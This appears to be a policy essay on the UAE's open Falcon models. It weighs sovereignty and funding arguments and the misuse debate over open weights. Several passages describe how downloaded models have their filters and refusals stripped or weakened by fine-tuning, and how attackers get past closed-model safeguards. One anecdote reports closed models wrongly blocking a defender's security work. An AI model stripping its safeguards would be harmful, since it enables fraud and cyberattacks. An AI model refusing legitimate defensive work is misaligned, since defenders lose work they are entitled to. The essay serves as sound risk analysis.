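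Falcon has become a minor participant in open-source AI. A TII representative told Gulf News that people had downloaded the first Falcon models more than 43 million times by early 2024. In May 2025 the institute put the total for all Falcon models at 55 million. Download counts are rough, partly because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but judging by these two figures, interest seems to have slowed a good deal after the first year.

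In February 2026, two years after TII launched the foundation at the World Governments Summit, Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, made the case for open models to an audience of governments at the same summit. Dayanand (2026) reports in *WGS 2026* that Tsai said a country can put an open model on its own computers, and that whatever it does next has "nothing to do with the original open source model maker". Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, agreed that open models offer governments a clearer path to control. Both men were praising open models in general, though Tsai's company makes some of the most popular ones.

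Tsai is right that the maker has little control over a copy once someone has downloaded it. This makes the dominance of a few Chinese developers less worrying than the dominance of a few closed ones would be. If Alibaba stopped publishing, people could keep using and adapting every Qwen model already released. They would then fall behind unless someone else paid to train the next one.

Open models are hard to fund because they earn very little. Mozilla estimates they account for about a third of AI use and 4% of the revenue. That is mostly good for users, but developers need another source of money for the next generation, such as a government in TII's case. Tsai said the companies best placed to profit are those that combine models with a cloud business, and Alibaba is one of them. Palihapitiya added that a country still needs power, data centres and finance to run a free model. Open weights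 therefore do more to weaken the few companies that own the best models than the few that own the computers.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The strongest illustration of Al Bannai's argument is a later event, not one of his own examples. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign use of its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the public version, Claude Fable 5. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and restored them on 1 July. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the order as evidence that the US needs a more stable system of regulation. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, called the ban "chaotic".

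A health ministry outside the US that had built its letter-writing system on Fable 5 would have lost access for 19 days, through no fault of its own or of Anthropic's. It could have switched to another supplier, but its doctors would have had to check the new supplier's summaries first. A ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines would have carried on without interruption.

Foreign governments can't easily judge how likely this is to happen again. The administration has since settled on a framework for advanced models but has not published it, and Conner lists which models it covers as an open question. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

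Open weights would not protect a country from every such order. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish their weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Chips and cloud services are the obvious candidates. A ministry that rents American cloud computers to run Falcon could lose them as suddenly as it could lose Fable 5. If it owns its chips, they will keep working, and a ban on new ones would affect it only when it needed to replace them or train a larger model. Abu Dhabi is in this position too, since it publishes its own models but relies on the US for advanced chips.

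## The 2025 remarks on regulation and the objection from misuse

Until the end of 2024, Al Bannai's public arguments were about who benefits from AI and who controls it. In 2025 he also talked about how governments should regulate it. The strongest argument for restricting open models is the risk of misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example in fraud, cyberattacks or weapons work.

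### DeepSeek and "delusional" regulation

Al Bannai spoke to the news agency AFP at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best and had apparently cost little to build. Shares in American technology companies fell sharply. *UAE to launch DeepSeek-inspired AI models* (Harris, 2025) quotes Al Bannai calling DeepSeek's success "fantastic news". He took it as proof that "small teams, agile teams, agile countries" could still compete, and said the UAE would launch models that drew on what DeepSeek had shown. His quoted remarks praise a small team's speed but do not mention that R1's weights were open.

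"Trying to assume any country can regulate AI, I think is delusional," Al Bannai said, because another country will not regulate in the same way. If one country writes strict rules, "the other guy might be more practical, and life will move on." He still wanted regulation to concentrate on "a few areas that matter" without stifling growth, but he did not name those areas or explain who should regulate them if no country can.

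His point is partly right, but "delusional" is too strong a word. A law in the UAE cannot stop a developer in China from publishing a model. A government can still regulate how models are used at home, for instance by forbidding hospitals to use a model that nobody has tested on patients' records. Large markets can also influence companies abroad. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts. In June 2026, a single US government order took two of Anthropic's models away from users around the world.

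Al Bannai sounded less certain in May 2025, at the Governance of Emerging Technologies Summit in Abu Dhabi. Cabral reports in *Governments urged to keep up with new tech* that Al Bannai described a "big dilemma" between speeding up experiments and taking ethical care. He asked whether governments should put the brakes on until they have "high assurance", but did not answer. He warned that overregulation could have unintended results, and said it seemed "extremely hard to put any massive brakes on".

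The dilemma is harder for open models than for closed ones, though he did not say so. A company can release a closed model early, watch what people do with it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer who publishes weights needs the assurance beforehand because they can't be withdrawn.

### What he and TII have said about misuse

We found no direct answer in English from Al Bannai on the misuse of downloaded weights. He could have given one at the 2024 World Governments Summit, where one of his sessions was with the CNN correspondent Anna Stewart. The programme entry, World Governments Summit's *The Next Chapter*, lists a discussion of AI's challenges for public policy, but we found no transcript. TIME's 2024 profile does not mention misuse. He may still think it important, since interviewers may not have asked about it, and it could be one of his "few areas that matter".

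In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, Hakim Hacid of TII says that TII is building tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse. TII also keeps the right to change its terms or add other measures if safety problems appear. It trains its models with human feedback, removes harmful content, and works with international AI safety organisations, which he does not name.

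The monitoring tools could work well on TII's own services. If a fraudster uses Falcon through TII's app, his requests pass through computers that TII controls, and TII can close his account. If he runs a downloaded copy on his own machine, TII receives no data about his use. TII could build reporting software into the download, but he could remove it. TII could still search public websites for altered versions of Falcon and ask the sites to remove them.

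New terms would mainly affect people who obey them. The health ministry from the earlier example would comply, and a company that openly sold a harmful service would risk a lawsuit, but a fraudster who is already breaking the law is less likely to be deterred. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta's open models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although Meta's licence explicitly forbade it.

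Training is more promising because its effects are in the weights, so every copy includes them. How long they last depends on the method TII used. If the model learned how to do something harmful and was then trained to refuse, further training can undo the refusal and leave the knowledge intact. If TII removed the harmful material before training, there is much less to recover. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which filtering the training data resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though filtering may also remove some useful abilities. Hacid's brief remark about "removing harmful content" does not make clear which method TII uses.

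In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, he also argues that "transparency often strengthens safety", because people around the world can test and criticise a model. They can do this with Falcon's weights, but much less with its training data, because TII has not published most of it.

### The critics' case

Critics of open release worry first that nobody can reverse it. A website such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which will deter casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it somewhere else. The provider of a closed model can correct a dangerous fault for every user at once, but if TII publishes a corrected Falcon, a criminal may prefer to keep the faulty one.

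People with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers of closed models often add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers. Someone running a downloaded model can switch these off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls trivial. Removing refusals from the weights themselves takes some further work, but many people have done it. According to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

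Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The ministry might fine-tune Falcon on patient letters, check that the model writes good letters, and never notice that it had become more likely to help with something dangerous. Özcan and colleagues point out that standard tests often miss such changes.

Finally, nobody can monitor how people use an open model on their own computers. The provider of a closed model might notice an account that asks for hundreds of fake bank messages, but with an open model the same misuse may go unnoticed until it has victims. The EU's code acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor open models after release, so it encourages them to do more beforehand.

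Closed models have weaknesses too. The *International AI Safety Report* says that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate and could steal a closed model's weights, although it reports no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Unlike the developer of an open model, a closed provider who discovers an attack can usually respond to it.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. That seems a little too strict, since two years without a catastrophe is some evidence about the safety of the models of those years. But it is little evidence about more capable models, and smaller harms are easy to miss when nobody is monitoring.

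### Deciding release by tested risk

The critics do not want to ban open weights. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the model is safe enough. Government AI safety institutes would work with weapons and infrastructure experts to define dangerous abilities and ways to test for them.

The developer would have to test the model as a criminal might use it, which means removing the safeguards first. OpenAI did something like this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, measured how well it did, and concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available.

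The results would determine who gets access to a model. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable for science, the developer could give it only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the developer's computers without receiving the weights. The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release in any of these ways.

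The plan depends on standards that do not yet exist. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own rules, without outside supervision. Petropoulos and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

It would also create new gatekeepers. Someone would have to decide whether an engineer at a ministry in Tashkent counted as an approved user. If mostly American and European institutes decided, Al Bannai could reasonably object that the few were in control again. He has not made this objection, but it would fit his other arguments. The critics could answer it by giving countries such as Uzbekistan a real say in the standards.

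### Marginal risk and other replies

Defenders of open release often reply that we should look at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with other models and tools. A fraudster who wants a convincing fake letter from a bank can already get one from dozens of models. If TII publishes another model of the same quality, he gains almost nothing, so TII would not make anyone safer by withholding it.

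This is a good way to think about a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. Suppose that ten releases each make a certain kind of attack 10% more likely. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but the attack ends up about 2.6 times as likely as at the start (1.1 to the tenth power). The *International AI Safety Report* warns about this build-up.

The comparison also has to account for safeguards. A closed model may be as capable as a new open one, but it has filters, and the company that runs it can close users' accounts. Publishing the open model could therefore add considerable risk without adding any new capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how much risk open models add compared with closed ones as unclear.

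Open models also help people defend against attacks. Researchers can look for faults inside them, and security teams can run them without a company's permission. 0dev, a small news digest site, reports that when Hugging Face was fighting off an autonomous AI system, American closed models mistook its defensive work for an attack and blocked it, so the company used a Chinese open model instead. The source is weak, but the problem is believable because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things. According to Artifacts' *Open it up*, several technology companies formed an alliance to share open AI tools for defence in response to an incident involving OpenAI. That incident was probably the same attack.

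Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, saying that the dangers of misuse are "very widely overstated" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He called limiting access to AI for security reasons "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He thinks the greater danger is that a handful of American and Chinese companies will filter everyone's information. LeCun has a stake in the matter because he helped start Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model with participants from the UAE and other countries.

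At the same event, LeCun argued that finding a recipe for a biological weapon is relatively easy but building the weapon is incredibly complicated. This is a serious reply, because a language model cannot do the laboratory work. It is weaker for cyberattacks because, unlike a printed book, a model can write the harmful code and, with the right tools, run it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses fairly little concern about open models taking over by themselves, because closed models are about six months ahead and would give some warning. It calls human misuse "more troubling", since AI systems can already hack effectively.

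LeCun answers that a system that finds weaknesses in software can also help the software's owner repair them. That is true, but a hospital has to install the repair on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. A few months' warning would help a well-staffed bank much more than a rural clinic.

### Where the positions differ

| Question | Al Bannai | Hacid, for TII | The critics | LeCun |
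|---|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is misuse of open weights? | No direct answer found | Serious enough to need tools against it | Serious, and growing as models improve | Much less serious than many people think |
| What should a developer do before release? | Not stated | Follow "responsible release practices" | Test the model with its safeguards removed | Not limit access on security grounds |
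| What can be done after release? | Not stated | Observe use and change the terms | Very little, so society must prepare | Use the same models for defence |
| What should governments do? | Regulate "a few areas that matter" | Set standards and make developers accountable | Agree on common thresholds for release | Support open models |
| What is the danger in keeping models closed? | A few companies control AI | Access becomes a privilege | Researchers and poorer users lose out | Harm to democracy and culture |

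Like Al Bannai, Özcan and colleagues object to uneven rules, which let one developer publish what another considers dangerous. They note that Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 model as possibly helpful to people building weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. They admit that general tests do not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Al Bannai takes the unevenness as a reason to regulate less, whereas the critics want countries to agree on the same rules. Both could get what they want if the release of dangerous weights became one of Al Bannai's "few areas that matter".

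### Whether rivals' behaviour justifies release

Al Bannai was talking about national laws when he said that someone else will not regulate in the same way. The same reasoning could be applied to open weights: TII may as well publish a model, because a rival will publish something similar if it does not. Al Bannai has not made this argument, but it is a natural extension of his remark and common among supporters of open release.

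The extended argument works when a similar open model is already available, because TII would lose reputation and its users' goodwill by withholding its own model without preventing misuse. It works less well when the rival's model has not yet been released. If TII could publish a dangerous model today and DeepSeek would publish an equivalent one in four months, waiting would give hospitals and banks four more months to repair their systems. The argument fails if the rivals reason the same way, because each would be releasing its model on the grounds that the others were about to.

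A country that fears losing the AI race also has a reason to build models quickly, but it doesn't need to give them away. The UAE could train a powerful model, use it in its own ministries and sell it through AI71, all without publishing the weights. Al Bannai's reasons for publishing are the ones he gave earlier, such as access and control, and competition with other countries adds little to them. A mistake in regulation is also easier to correct than a bad release, because a parliament can repeal a law but TII can't take back weights it has published.

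### Small and large Falcons

The objection from misuse is weak against most Falcon models. Recent Falcons are fairly small, and Chinese developers offer far more capable open models, so a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to choose Falcon. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

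Small models can still do harm, however. They run on ordinary laptops, so an attacker needs no cloud company that might notice the misuse, and they can be unusually good at one thing. Falcon Arabic was trained on text in regional dialects, which many larger models may handle less well, so it could help a fraudster write to elderly people in the Arabic they speak at home. This example is hypothetical, but TII should probably look there first, because the marginal risk is highest where a model has few competitors.

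The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to danger, because engineers keep getting more ability out of smaller models, as TII says it did with Falcon-H1. Özcan and colleagues still treat it as a useful proxy, but a rule that exempted every model of that size or smaller would need frequent revision.

The larger model that Al Bannai described to TIME in 2024 was supposed to compete with GPT-4o. Releasing it openly would have been significant then. It would add much less risk today, at least in handling text, because anyone can download R1, which matched a newer OpenAI model on several benchmarks in January 2025. A model that could also imitate voices would need separate tests.

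The objection becomes strong if Abu Dhabi publishes a model that is better at something dangerous than every other open model. Hacid has said that TII cares more about efficiency than about scale alone, so such a model is less likely to come from Falcon soon. But Fast Company ME's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off* reports that the government is ready to commit more money and computing power, and that the country's next models are expected to be significantly more powerful.

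Such a model would also test Al Bannai's promise to keep Falcon "perpetually" open. The critics want ATRC to run the tests before deciding whether to publish, but if the promise covers every future Falcon, ATRC has already decided to publish. He could limit the promise to models that pass the tests, and he would give up very little by doing so with the models TII releases now.
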